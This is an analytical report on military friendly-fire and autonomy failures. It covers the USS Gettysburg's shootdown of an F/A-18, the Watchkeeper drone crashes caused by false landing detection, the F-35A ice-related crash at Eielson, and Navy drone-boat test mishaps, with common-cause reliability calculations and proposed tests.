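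The USS Gettysburg directed air defence for the carrier and its escorts. The War Zone's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser* describes it as the first cruiser of its class to complete a deep modernisation, which included its air defences. CAPSS (2026), an Indian think tank on air power, writes that the ship still deployed with known problems in three systems: identification friend or foe (IFF), the Link 16 data network and the Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC), which shares radar data between ships. The Navy released its 152-page investigation in December 2025, with many of the conclusions blacked out.

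### The sequence of events

Marine Corps Times gives the times of the shots in Zulu, the military name for Greenwich time, and its earlier times are presumably on the same clock. Yemen is three hours ahead, so 11:25 pm Zulu was 2:25 am there. (Some accounts put the shootdown shortly before 2 am or around 3 am local time.)

At about 5 pm the strike group launched its first attack on the Houthis, the Iran-backed movement in Yemen that had been firing on shipping. The Gettysburg had reached the Red Sea only on 18 December and had taken no part in planning the attack. The air wing's briefing on air defence did not reach every unit involved, and the air and missile defence commander had not fully approved it. Link 16 was down from about 6 pm until just after 9 pm.

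The Houthis struck back sooner than the Americans expected, and commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships. The change surprised the Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, enough that he called his superiors to voice concern. Fabey reports in *Investigations highlight mishaps of USS Harry S Truman deployment in Red Sea* that the group spent several hours defending itself. It shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, according to The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*.

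As the aircraft came back, some radio messages went unacknowledged, and observers on the Gettysburg came to believe every friendly aircraft had landed. A new watch took over in the combat information center, the room from which the crew fights, while the jets were still returning. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new operators did not know IFF was malfunctioning. The cruiser was also landing its own helicopter, and the crew had to cut back radar coverage until shortly before the shots. Two fighters on their way to the carrier appeared on the screens as "unknown", and the crew took them for cruise missiles.

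The Gettysburg fired the first missile at 11:25 pm at a two-seat jet that had been refuelling other aircraft. The jet's crew at first assumed the missile was chasing a drone, but ejected when it turned towards them. In the same minute, the strike group's legal officer noticed "blue tracks", the marking for friendly aircraft, on what the group had taken for a cruise missile. Someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us."

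By 11:26 pm the ship had fired again, at a second jet about a minute behind the first. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the pilot lit the afterburners and felt the aircraft shake as the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind it. The cruiser also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire. On the carrier, the battle watch captain, the officer following the fight for the admiral, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report.

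### What each source contributes, and its state that night

A ship's radar measures where an object is and how it moves, but does not show whose it is. The crew has to identify the object from other sources, and a cruiser has several.

IFF is the most direct safeguard. Its current encrypted form is Mode 5, the successor to the Mode 4 that failed on the Tornado in 2003. In Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three cruisers of this type, explains that the ship's combat system automatically sends a Mode 5 challenge before any shot and prevents the crew from firing at a target that gives a valid answer. If the reply does not get through, nothing blocks the shot. The strike group was also at its highest level of air warning, under which ships were to destroy anything "not positively identified as friendly".

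Every aircraft on Link 16 regularly broadcasts its position and identity without being challenged, and the ships display this information. CEC pools radar measurements from several ships and aircraft so that all of them follow the same tracks. Eyer believes CEC would have identified the jet independently of the other systems. A cruiser also has receivers that can recognise an aircraft by the signals from that aircraft's radar, and an E-2D radar aircraft adds a view from above.

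| Source | What it contributes | State on the night | Could the watch team see the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's radar | Position and movement | Reduced coverage during the helicopter landing | Yes, the ship had reduced it itself |
| IFF | Coded reply from a friendly aircraft | Intermittent faults | Hardly; earlier failures were known aboard, but not to the new watch |
| Link 16 | The aircraft's own report of position and identity | Three-hour outage, and many shorter losses in the preceding days | The outage, yes; a single missing report, no |
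| CEC | Shared tracks built from several radars | Out of use, according to Eyer | Yes, but the ship did not report it |
| Electronic-warfare receivers | Recognition of the jet's radar signals | One report stuck in the computer, according to Eyer | No |
| E-2D aircraft | A second radar picture from above | Radar trouble | Unclear |

The IFF problems best show why a partial fault can be harder to handle than a total one. Sailors told the investigators that the display sometimes showed an old reply as if it were current, and that Mode 5 replies sometimes did not appear at all. They also said the system sometimes failed to match a reply with the shared track from CEC, which left the ship with an identity and a moving object but no link between them. Other sailors' reports described "spiral tracks", presumably tracks that curled away from the aircraft's real path. An operator looking at any one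 of these screens would still see plenty of aircraft with correct labels.

Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) says, without naming its source, that the ship's identification systems broke down 11 times a day, or about once every two hours. If the figure is right, a quick check had a fair chance of happening while the systems were working, and each recovery would have looked like a repair.

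Eyer also attributes the joint failure of several sources to the program that receives their messages, the command-and-decision program in Aegis, the combat system that connects the cruiser's sensors to its missiles. He writes that Link 16 position reports, electronic-warfare reports and Mode 5 replies tended to get stuck in this program on the Gettysburg, and that the Navy's engineers had delivered it without telling the ship about these faults. If he is right, three sources that looked independent to the crew all depended on the same faulty program, and their joint failure was partly a common-cause failure.

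Eyer wrote his account in early 2025, relying on people who knew parts of the story, and later information supports much of it. The investigation lists the ship's IFF and its Link 16 position reports among the deficient equipment. When the Navy released the findings, an officer told reporters that the software problem with IFF was "not just a cruiser issue" and existed across the fleet. Eyer is still the only source for the stuck electronic-warfare report. He also passes on a report that the jet was not transmitting on Link 16 at all. A silent transmitter and a stuck message look the same on the cruiser's screen, because the friendly symbol is missing in both cases.

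### How tolerable losses added up

Crews can fight with any one of these systems out of order, and often do. Losing several at once is much worse, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 20 friendly aircraft and two enemy missiles approach a ship during the night. The ship has four ways to recognise a friendly aircraft (IFF, Link 16, CEC and the electronic-warfare receivers). Each misses one friendly aircraft in 20, independently of the others, and none ever mistakes a missile for a friend. All four then miss the same aircraft once in 20 × 20 × 20 × 20 = 160,000 cases.

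| Condition of the ship | Friendly aircraft that no source recognises | Chance that an unrecognised object is friendly |
|---|---|---|
| Everything works | 1 in 160,000 | 0.006% |
| CEC is out | 1 in 8,000 | 0.1% |
| Link 16 also misses half | 1 in 800 | 1% |
| IFF also misses half | 1 in 80 | 11% |
| Half the electronic-warfare reports also get stuck | 1 in 8 | 56% |

The last column gives unrecognised friendly aircraft as a share of those aircraft and the missiles combined. In the bottom row, an average of 20 × 1/8 = 2.5 friendly aircraft go unrecognised and there are two missiles, so the share is 2.5/4.5, or 56%.

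When everything is working, an order to destroy anything not positively identified as friendly is very safe for the ship's own pilots. In the bottom row, the odds that it is right are worse than even. The screen shows "unknown" in both cases, and no alarm sounds as conditions worsen, because no component has crossed a set limit. Even in the bottom row, seven out of eight friendly aircraft are still labelled correctly, so the display looks broadly healthy. The calculation also assumes that the failures are independent. If one program was holding up three kinds of message, the real odds fell faster.

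The helicopter landing may have caused the cruiser to lose a correct identification of the jet. According to Station HYPO, at least one operator received a valid Mode 5 reply from the jet. The cruiser then shut down a large part of its radar to protect the helicopter. When the radar picked the jet up again, someone labelled it a "vampire", the Navy's word for an incoming anti-ship missile. A combat system attaches an identity to a track, so if the track lapses, the new one presumably starts without an identity, and someone has to notice that both tracks belong to the same aircraft. The crew knew about the gap in radar coverage but apparently missed that it could also erase an aircraft's identity.

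### What the crew knew, and who spoke up

Much of the equipment trouble was on record long before December. Ubiratã Online, reprinting a Business Insider story, reports that early in the deployment the Navy had identified "significant degradation" in the system that connects the Gettysburg with other units, affecting identification, shared tracking and the coordination of weapons. IFF had failed repeatedly in the weeks before the shootdown, and the strike group had done essentially nothing about it. Yet the sailors on watch that night acted on what the investigators called "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. The IFF failure was silent to them even though others had seen it, and a note in the watch handover would have alerted them to it.

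The Navy's summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), gives three causes and does not mention equipment. The causes are little integrated training, little cohesion across the group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup is the Navy's term for speaking up, and insisting, when a colleague or superior is about to make a mistake.

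Eyer gives two examples of how communication failed. The electronic-warfare operator who recognised the jet reported it by pressing a button instead of calling it out across the room. A woman elsewhere in the group said on the air defence radio circuit that the jet was friendly, but she did not repeat it forcefully enough to be heard above the noise. The investigators also found that people ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire, and that the carrier and the cruiser gave aircrews conflicting information.

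The investigators wrote that Hodges had "low situational awareness", and the team around him could not help him regain it. They thought physical and psychological strain might have reduced the watch team's understanding, and tiredness may have contributed.

The Navy also expects a second check from higher command. Under "command by negation", a subordinate such as the air defence commander acts without asking, and the admiral or the battle watch captain intervenes only to forbid an action. Silence therefore counts as approval, much as it did with a Patriot battery in automatic mode. According to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*, the investigation concluded that the admiral should have stopped the second shot. That would have been difficult, since the ship fired the second missile within about a minute of the first. The five minutes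 without an order cannot explain the loss of the first jet, because they are counted from the report of that engagement. But they left the third aircraft exposed when people on the carrier already suspected what was happening.

More practice together might have made those exchanges quicker. The Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days, and over the deployment the cruiser and the carrier were apart for nearly 60% of their time at sea. One strike group official told investigators that the group's joint exercise at sea should have lasted longer than two days, because the group never had time to find out that something did not work and try it another way.

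### Was it a bad decision or an accident waiting to happen?

The investigators held Hodges responsible. They judged that the decision to shoot was neither reasonable nor prudent, and was "wrong when measured against the totality of information available" to him. They accepted that earlier decisions, some beyond his control, had constrained him, but thought he had been able to understand and make up for the defective equipment and weak training. They also found that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shot.

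Eyer puts far more weight on the software faults, which he thinks combined that night to make the engagement "inevitable". Before the report came out, he warned that the Navy tends to blame one captain and leave the wider problem unaddressed.

Eyer's own evidence does not support the word "inevitable." He concedes that the crew might have avoided the shot by following its procedures, and he describes at least two people on the ship who had correctly identified the jet. More than 30 American surface warships fought in the same campaign, and the IFF software problem was common to the fleet, yet no other ship is known to have shot down a friendly aircraft. There was at least one other close call, in February 2024, when a German warship fired at an American Reaper drone and the missiles never reached it because the ship's radar system malfunctioned. But if the software defect by itself made a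 shootdown likely, there should have been more of them in two years of fighting. The Gettysburg had that defect and was also operating without CEC, with a new watch that nobody had warned and a crew that hardly knew the strike group.

The investigation's standard also has a weakness, because the "totality of information" was spread over two ships and several rooms, and Hodges did not have it in front of him. His screen showed an unknown object approaching the carrier after hours of missile attacks, when the crew believed all its own aircraft were down. The rough calculation in the background section supports firing under those conditions. With 18 people at risk and two in the jet, holding fire required 90% certainty that the aircraft was friendly, and even the worst row of the table above gives only 56%.

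That calculation assumes he had to choose at once between firing and holding. The investigators have the better argument here, because if there was time, he could have asked. Asking over the radio or across the room takes seconds, and in this case somebody at the other end knew the answer. Had he known that IFF was missing replies, he would also have had a reason to ask. The decision was therefore wrong mainly because he skipped a quick check, and the hidden condition of the equipment largely explains why nobody in the room thought the check was needed. Bradley Martin, a retired Navy captain now at the research organisation RAND, told Task & Purpose much the same thing. He said the defective systems made misidentification more likely, the watch team was not proficient enough, and the order to fire was preventable.

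Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in Europe and Africa, accepted part of the blame. He wrote that he had failed to assess the strike group's total accumulated risk from its equipment and level of training, and that an accurate assessment would have inspired "a questioning attitude". The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting the Aegis software and started 15 training initiatives. Hodges left his command in January 2025, at the end of a standard two-year tour, according to The Washington Times.

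Air defences may have shot down friendly aircraft again in 2026, but no investigation of such a case appears to be public yet. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the loss of three American F-15Es in March to Kuwaiti air defences. A day later, Rogoway (2026) relayed a report in The War Zone that a Kuwaiti fighter had shot them down, and Air Data News notes that neither government has confirmed which weapon was involved. Slayton's *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'* (2026) quotes a preliminary assessment that attributes the loss of an American F-16 near the strait on 4 December 2026 to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft".

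## Two aircraft types that concluded they were on the ground: Watchkeeper and the F-35

The Patriot crews and the watch aboard the Gettysburg had wrong information about another crew's aircraft, but software can also have wrong information about the aircraft it is flying. Two of the British Army's Watchkeeper surveillance drones crashed, in October 2014 and November 2015, because their flight computers registered a landing while the drones were still in the air. An American F-35A fighter crashed in Alaska in January 2025 after its computer made the same error. Nobody died, and none of the three flights involved a decision to fire. But armed drones use the same kind of logic to take off, fly and land, and it can fail in the same way.

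### Mode logic

An aircraft needs one set of control rules in the air and another on the runway. In flight, the computer moves the control surfaces to hold the right speed and angle. After touchdown, it may idle the engine, press the nose wheel down for steering, or stop correcting small movements because the runway holds the aircraft level. Mode logic is the part of the software that determines whether the aircraft is in the air or on the ground and selects the matching rules.

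The software infers that the aircraft is on the ground from signs such as a low height, a bump or a compressed landing-gear leg, because no instrument measures this directly. If the inference is wrong, commands that would be correct on the ground can wreck the aircraft. For example, pushing the nose down is correct after a landing but starts a dive at a height of seven metres.

Designers also usually make mode logic stay in the "on the ground" state once it is entered, because aircraft often bounce when they land and would be hard to handle if their control rules changed at every bounce. As a result, an aircraft that enters this state wrongly can remain in it after the reading that triggered it has changed.

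### How Watchkeeper lands

Watchkeeper is 6.5 metres long, has a wingspan of almost 11 metres and weighs up to 500 kilograms. Thales UK led the programme, and the Israeli company Elbit supplied the air vehicles. Elbit's Hermes 450 was the drone's forerunner. The crew sits in a container on the airfield and cannot move the control surfaces directly. It sends commands such as "land", and the flight computer carries them out.

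The fullest account of that computer's landing software is the Defence Safety Authority's *Service Inquiry Watchkeeper 006* (2016), the official report on the second crash. A normal landing goes like this:

1. At the connect point, the last waypoint of the return route, the drone lowers its flaps, slows to about 55 knots and switches on two laser altimeters under its body. It then joins a glide path that slopes down at three degrees.
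2. At the final approach point, at least 1,200 metres from touchdown, holding the glide path takes priority.
3. At the underrun point, between 500 and 2,000 metres from touchdown, the computer checks the laser altimeters against each other and against its other height data. If they pass, it uses them to correct the GPS height.
4. Seven metres above the runway, the drone halves its angle of descent and lines itself up with the runway. Engineers call this the semi-flare.
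5. At one metre, the computer opens the "ground touch window" and starts looking for the signs of a landing.
6. Once it has registered ground contact, the tail surfaces push the nose down so that the nose wheel can steer, the engine idles, and a cable across the runway catches the drone's hook.

The Hermes 450 had a mechanical switch on its main landing gear that closed under the aircraft's weight. Some of these switches failed, and Watchkeeper had to use rough airstrips that were more likely to break them, so Thales preferred to infer ground contact in software. Watchkeeper has a switch on its nose leg that keeps the high-powered laser and the radar turned off while the drone is on the ground, but the flight computer does not use it to decide whether the drone has landed.

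The software bases its inference on two measurements. The first is the pitch rate *q*, in degrees per second, which is negative when the nose is dropping. The second, called *A* here, is the difference between the drone's vertical acceleration and that of steady flight, in metres per second squared. *A* is positive when the drone is momentarily heavier than usual, as when its wheels hit the runway, and negative when it is lighter.

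| State the computer registers | Condition | Event the designers had in mind |
|---|---|---|
| Ground touch window opens | Height below 1 m for 0.1 seconds | Wheels about to touch |
| Ground touch | *A* − *q* above 7 for 0.1 seconds | Main wheels bump, nose drops |
| Air jump | Vertical acceleration above −9 m/s² (steady flight gives −9.8) | Drone bounces |
| On ground | *A* above 0.9 m/s² for 0.1 seconds | Drone settles after the bounce |
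| Timeout, then automatic abort | Landing roll not reached within 2.8 seconds of the low height readings | Landing has gone wrong |

The second row is the weak test. Suppose the bump in a real landing gives an *A* of 4 and the nose drops at 5 degrees a second. The result is 4 − (−5) = 9, which is above 7. Now suppose the drone is high in the air and pushes its nose down at 12 degrees a second, which makes it lighter and gives an *A* of −4. The result is −4 − (−12) = 8, which is also above 7. The designers looked for a bump and a dropping nose together because the combination is rare in normal flight, but subtraction lets a fast enough nose drop make up for a missing bump. A rule that required each sign separately would have rejected the second case.

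As a backup to this rule, the computer aborts a landing and sends the drone around again if a measurement goes out of limits. An abort also resets the ground state to "in air". Crews can switch off many of the abort causes individually, or use master override to switch off all automatic aborts, so that only the crew can stop the landing. Master override was intended for cases in which flying another circuit would put people in danger. With it on, if the laser altimeters fail or disagree after the underrun point, the computer rejects them and opens the ground touch window at 20 metres instead of one metre, to allow for errors in the GPS height.

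### West Wales Airport, October 2014

On 16 October 2014, a civilian crew from UAV Tactical Systems, a joint venture of Thales and Elbit, was training with Watchkeeper WK031, according to Shephard Media's *Watchkeeper report details crash factors* and FlightGlobal. Thunderstorms were approaching, and the crew decided to return after 90 minutes. The crew worried that the laser altimeters would misread over a wet runway and that a mismatch between them would make the drone abort, so it disabled the abort for altimeter differences and then selected master override.

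The window opened at 20 metres instead of the usual one metre. At its normal speed and angles, the drone takes about 18 seconds to descend from 20 metres and little more than one second from one metre. The computer was therefore checking for signs of a landing long before the drone could land, in turbulent air that could produce the same signs. It registered a ground touch, and the drone pitched down into the runway.

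Press accounts of the inquiry give different heights. IBTimes UK's *Oops! Multi-million pound UK Army surveillance drone crashed due to computer glitch* puts the false touchdown at about 20 metres, while FlightGlobal puts the drone at 10 to 15 feet (three to five metres). Both may be right. If the software worked as it did in the second crash, it registered the landing early but acted on it only at the semi-flare, so the lower figure would be the height at which the drone dived.

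This was a silent failure for the crew because the landing system indicated that the drone had landed, and they learned of the crash from a call on the tower's radio frequency. They then tried to cut the engine, but this had no effect. IBTimes UK reports that the inquiry did not blame the crew for the accident and found that the manufacturer had supplied too little information about the override.

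### Boscombe Down, November 2015

WK006, operated by an Army crew training to become instructors, took off from Boscombe Down in Wiltshire in thick fog just after 11 am on 2 November 2015. When it returned in mid-afternoon, the cloud base was below 100 feet and visibility on the ground was 200 metres. The radar equipment that normally guides the landing had broken down, so the drone would have to land by GPS, which the rules allowed.

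The drone reached the connect point about 110 metres up, with cloud below it. Its laser altimeters work well only up to 30 metres, according to the technical manual, or 50, according to their maker. At 110 metres they should not have detected the ground, but they picked up reflections from the cloud and gave heights of less than a metre on all three approaches.

| Approach | Aborts switched off | Laser readings at the connect point | Landing signs registered | Result |
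|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15:38 | Ground proximity | 0.53 m and 0.85 m | None | Automatic abort on timeout |
| 15:42 | Ground proximity | 0.25 m and 0.78 m | Ground touch, air jump | Automatic abort on timeout |
| 15:49 | All | 0.34 m and 0.94 m | Ground touch, air jump, on ground | Crash |

The first two approaches failed safely. The computer had the wrong height on both, and on the second it also falsely detected a landing. When no landing roll followed within 2.8 seconds, it aborted the approach and cleared the false state. By the third approach the crew, after talking to the officer who had authorised the flight, had selected master override. The software behaved as before, but with the override on, nothing aborted the approach.

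The drone arrived slightly above the glide path and dropped its nose to join it, at up to 12 degrees a second. This manoeuvre met almost all the conditions on the list. The fast nose drop counted as a ground touch, and the resulting fall in the drone's apparent weight counted as a bounce. When its apparent weight rose slightly again, presumably as it settled on its new path, the computer registered that the drone had come to rest on the runway. The drone was then 325 feet (99 metres) up, three and a half seconds after the connect point.

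For the next 57 seconds nothing visible happened, because none of the computer's approach steps used the ground state. Avižienis and colleagues would call the false ground state a latent error. At the semi-flare, seven metres up, the next step was to wait for ground contact. The state was already "on ground", so the computer moved on within a twentieth of a second and pushed the nose down. The drone hit the runway at an angle of 35 degrees, just over 100 metres short of its touchdown point. It slid for 120 metres, and the Army wrote it off.

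At the underrun point, 36 seconds after the false landing, Watchkeeper's computer compared the laser altimeter readings, by then 0.58 and 1.61 metres, with each other and with a true height of 41 metres. It correctly rejected both altimeters but kept the ground state, which it could not have reached without them. Software that discards a sensor should also reconsider whatever it has inferred from that sensor.

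An earlier comparison would have prevented the sequence. The Defence Safety Authority criticised the software for not checking the laser heights against GPS or barometric height at the connect point, when it first used them. Both sources were available then, and either would have shown an error of about 100 metres. The two laser readings also differed by 60 centimetres on the last approach, three times the limit that the computer applied later at the underrun point.

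### What the crew saw, and what others already knew

On each approach the crew saw the caution "LAND STATUS TIMEOUT". The caution was correct, but it reported only the missed deadline, not that the laser altimeters were reading less than a metre at over 300 feet. On the second and third approaches the screens also showed "Air Jump", indicating a bounce, although the drone had not touched the ground. The inquiry later worked out that this message meant the computer had registered a ground touch. It disappeared from the screens in the control container within about two seconds.

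The modes also confused the crew in another way. After the first abort, they sent the "land" command again, expecting the drone to resume its descent. In its new mode, the command restarted the landing route, and the drone turned away towards the first waypoint until the crew stopped it.

Switching off the ground-proximity abort in low cloud was standard practice, listed on the crew's reference cards, because cloud at the connect point was known to set off false warnings. (The setting was labelled "altitude deviation" because a known defect had swapped the names of two overrides.) So people already knew that the altimeters could register cloud as ground. The procedure silenced the resulting alarm but left the false height in the computer, and the ground touch window also used that height.

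According to The Register's *Poor software design led to second £1m Army spy drone crash*, Air Marshal Dick Garwood, then head of the Defence Safety Authority, wrote that since 2013 Thales had restricted flights at West Wales when there was cloud at the connect point, without telling the Army crews. He also objected that the user documents described Watchkeeper as an all-weather aircraft.

The crew could probably have waited, because the drone had started with fuel for about 14 hours and had flown for less than five. But they did not expect the weather to improve soon, it would be dark in about an hour, and the low-cloud procedure had led them to regard a landing in these conditions as normal. The inquiry named three causes, all outside the control container: the use of laser heights at the connect point, the cloud there, and flawed software logic. It judged that the decision to fly with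 low cloud in the forecast made the accident more likely.

A second drone crashed in this way a year after the first. The Military Aviation Authority had issued safety advice in February 2015, and the Army had resumed flying in March. The official *Service Inquiry into the Watchkeeper (WK031) Unmanned Air Vehicle (UAV) accident* (2016) did not appear until August 2016. Even a prompt repair might not have prevented the second crash if it had addressed only the first one's trigger. At West Wales, turbulence set off the false landing inside a window that opened at 20 metres because the altimeters had disagreed. At Boscombe Down, the altimeter readings themselves opened the window at 110 metres, and an ordinary turn of the nose then set off the false landing. A ban on master override in turbulence, for example, would have prevented only the first crash.

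Garwood rightly concluded that the risk would remain undefined until somebody showed that no other conditions could produce a false ground touch. This was hard for the Army to show because Elbit owned the document that specified the landing logic, and even the inquiry panel could read it only under the supervision of Thales and its joint venture. After another Watchkeeper crash in March 2017, Lieutenant General Felton found that both the ministry and Thales had "an incomplete level of detailed technical understanding" of the system, according to Janes.

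### The F-35A at Eielson, January 2025

The F-35 relies less on inference than Watchkeeper to determine whether it is on the ground. Sensors on its landing gear detect whether the aircraft's weight is on the wheels. Each leg contains a strut that works like a shock absorber, compressing under the aircraft's weight and extending when the wheels leave the runway, so a compressed strut normally means that the aircraft is on the ground.

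Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Contaminated Hydraulic Fluid, Ice Led to Fiery F-35 Crash in Alaska* traces the accident to a barrel of hydraulic fluid. The unit that serviced the aircraft at Eielson Air Force Base was short-staffed and had no dedicated manager for hazardous materials. It left barrels unlocked, and the barrel pump lacked a sealer that would have helped keep water out. The fluid in both the barrel and the cart that carried it to the aircraft contained more than twice the permitted amount of particles. After the crash, investigators found that the fluid in the landing gear was about 30% water.

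On 28 January 2025 the temperature was about −18°C. The jet stood outside for 40 minutes while the crews of five other jets dealt with minor faults, and the watery fluid in its nose gear froze. After take-off at 11.22 am, the nose gear did not retract properly. When the pilot lowered it again, the wheel pointed to the left.

A crooked nose wheel can pull an aircraft off the runway or tip it over. The pilot circled for about 50 minutes while he and a supervisor in the control tower consulted engineers from Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer. They decided to try a touch-and-go, in which the aircraft touches the runway and takes off again without stopping, hoping to knock the wheel straight. The pilot tried it at 12.18 pm, but the wheel stayed crooked. The group then suggested a second, faster attempt.

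By then ice had also formed in the main landing gear. The nose strut and the right main strut could no longer extend fully, so their sensors indicated weight on the wheels in mid-air. The left main strut still moved, but it also failed to extend when the jet touched the runway again at 12.48 pm and lifted off. All valid weight-on-wheels sensors then indicated that the aircraft was on the ground, according to the 354th Fighter Wing's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report Released for Eielson F-35 Crash*. The computer switched to its ground control rules while the jet was travelling at more than 250 miles an hour.

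The jet began to swing about and stopped responding to the pilot, who ejected 372 feet above the runway and suffered minor injuries. The empty aircraft climbed to 3,205 feet, stalled and crashed on the airfield. The Air Force valued the loss at $196.5 million.

So the attempted repair probably helped cause the crash. Each touchdown compressed the struts, and in that cold, ice could then keep them compressed. An ordinary landing might well have succeeded. Nine days later, water froze in the landing gear of another F-35 at the base, which could not fully retract or extend either. That jet's nose wheel also pointed to the left, and the pilot landed without noticing.

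The investigators took this landing as a sign that the first pilot could have landed safely too, but it was only one landing, after less time outside and in warmer weather, and nobody on the January call could have known about it. Their stronger criticism was that the people on the ground could have consulted a notice Lockheed Martin had issued in April 2024, which warned that the weight-on-wheels sensors could cause control problems, especially in extreme cold. The investigators thought the notice would have led them to advise a full stop or a controlled ejection instead of the second touch-and-go.

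### Why the sensors' agreement proved so little

A common form of redundancy uses three sensors and accepts the reading that at least two of them give. The F-35's logic seems to have been stricter. The nose and right main struts were already giving wrong indications before the second touch-and-go, but the jet kept using its in-flight control rules until the left strut gave a wrong indication too. If each strut counts as one sensor, a simple majority rule would have switched the jet to its ground rules earlier.

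Voting protects against a single broken sensor but not against a common-cause failure. Reliability engineers use the beta-factor model to estimate how much difference that makes. Let *p* be the probability that any one sensor fails, *n* the number of sensors, and β the share of a sensor's failures that come from a cause that hits all of them together. The probability that all of them fail is then

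P ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ.

The first term covers the shared cause and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. With *p* = 0.001, three sensors and no shared cause, all three fail together once in a billion cases. With β = 0.05, so that only one failure in twenty has a shared cause, the sum becomes

0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)³ = 0.00005 + 0.00000000086,

or about one in 20,000. A small shared cause has made the joint failure 50,000 times as likely.

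| Number of sensors | All fail, no shared cause | All fail, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 1 in 19,600 |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 20,000 |
| 4 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 20,000 |

After the second sensor, adding more of the same kind barely reduces the probability of joint failure. Reducing β has a much larger effect. With three sensors and a β of 0.01, the probability falls to about one in 100,000. Designers usually reduce β by combining sensors that work on different principles, such as a strut sensor and a GPS measurement of height, because ice in the hydraulic fluid does not affect a GPS receiver.

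In the example, the formula also implies that the shared cause accounts for more than 99.99% of false unanimous votes, in which all three sensors are wrong.

These figures are averages, and real conditions can be far worse. On a jet with watery fluid in its struts at −18°C, the chance of a frozen strut was higher than one in a thousand, and whatever froze one strut was likely to freeze the others. For that flight β was probably close to 1, which reduces the formula to P ≈ *p*, so three sensors gave about as much protection as one. Engineers rarely have data from enough accidents to measure β well, so they often choose it by judgement. A designer who had never thought of water in the fluid would have chosen it too low.

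The sensors on both aircraft appear to have worked. The F-35's sensors evidently reported correctly that the struts had not extended. Watchkeeper's laser altimeters measured the distance to cloud, and the inquiry found them in working order. In both aircraft, the error lay in inferring from these measurements that the aircraft was on the ground. A self-test cannot catch that error, and the word "valid" in the Air Force's summary means at most that the computer had found no problem with the sensors. Watchkeeper also had a second flight computer that could take over if the first developed a fault, but the logs recorded no such fault that day.

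### Tests that would have found these flaws

A simulator would have been enough to expose the Boscombe Down flaw. The tester would fly the simulated drone to the connect point at 110 metres, slightly above its glide path, and inject false messages that hold both laser altimeter readings at half a metre. The computer would then open the window and register the nose drop as a ground touch.

The result depends heavily on the settings and the test oracle. With only the ground-proximity abort switched off, the simulated drone aborts and flies around again, so an oracle that checks only for crashes would pass the run. An oracle that also checks the ground state would fail it while the drone was still 100 metres up. With master override on, the drone dives into the runway, and either oracle would fail the run.

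Watchkeeper has 11 specific overrides, which makes 2,048 combinations and may be too many to test. But master override switches off every automatic abort at once, so one run per injected fault with that setting covers the worst case. Crews also chose this setting when conditions were bad, so it was the one that most needed testing with bad data.

The West Wales flaw needs a different injection. The tester makes the two altimeters disagree after the underrun point, selects master override, and adds recorded turbulence to the acceleration and pitch data during the last 20 metres. Comparing the ground state with GPS height would not be a reliable check so close to the runway, because the designers had widened the window to allow for errors in that height. A simulator has the drone's true height, so it can check a stricter safety invariant, that the tail never pushes the nose down for steering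 while the wheels are above the runway.

For the F-35, a tester would hold the weight-on-wheels signals at "ground" during simulated flight. If the tester did this to one sensor at a time, as redundancy tests often do, the voting would appear to work and the aircraft would fly normally. The tester would have to hold all the signals at "ground" at once to reveal the loss of control. That test shows the consequence but not the likelihood, so an engineer might dismiss the failure as a one-in-a-billion coincidence. To answer that objection, a second test, on hardware, would fill a set of landing gear with watery fluid, chill it to −18°C, compress the struts and check whether they extend again.

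Lockheed Martin's notice suggests that the company already understood the consequence nine months before the crash, so more software testing might have added little. Checking the fluid for water would have removed the cause.

A runtime monitor could have protected both aircraft even if no one had foreseen cloud or ice. Before the control rules switched from flight to ground, the monitor would compare the aircraft's ground state with an independent height measurement and block the switch if the two conflicted. The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system also relies on a separate check of height and terrain. A monitor could also be wrong and keep an aircraft on flight rules for a while after a real landing. For an F-35, that would probably mean a longer or less steady roll along the runway, a much smaller loss than the one at Eielson.

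## US Navy drone boats that stopped or ran on during tests in 2025

A boat with a fault can usually cut its engine and float, whereas an aircraft has to keep flying. Three accidents during US Navy tests in 2025 show the limits of stopping as a safety measure. In May, a group of drone boats stopped together and got in the way of other vessels. In June, a drone boat that should have stayed inactive under tow started up and capsized the boat pulling it. In July, a moving drone boat ran into one that had stalled. Nobody was seriously hurt, and the Navy does not appear to have published a full investigation of any of the three.

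The Pentagon's $1 billion Replicator programme, launched in 2023, had until August 2025 to deliver thousands of air and sea drones. Two of the boats the Pentagon was testing were the GARC, a 16-foot craft from BlackSea Technologies, and the Corsair, a 24-foot craft from Saronic. The GARC's autonomy software, which steers the boat without a person, came from other companies, including Anduril and the defence contractor L3Harris, so commands had to pass from one company's software to another company's boat.

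### The May exercise

In the May test, the Navy was trying to launch 30 drone boats running Lattice, Anduril's autonomy software, when the boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled. They became a potential hazard to the other vessels in the exercise, and crews spent the night towing them to shore, finishing at 9 am. The Wall Street Journal reported this six months later, in a passage quoted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*

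In the Navy's routine follow-up report, which the Journal had seen, four sailors accused Anduril of misguiding the military and warned of safety violations. They said people could die unless someone corrected and checked the software configuration immediately. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. Both can be true, since a night of towing disabled boats among other ships can be dangerous even if nothing goes wrong.

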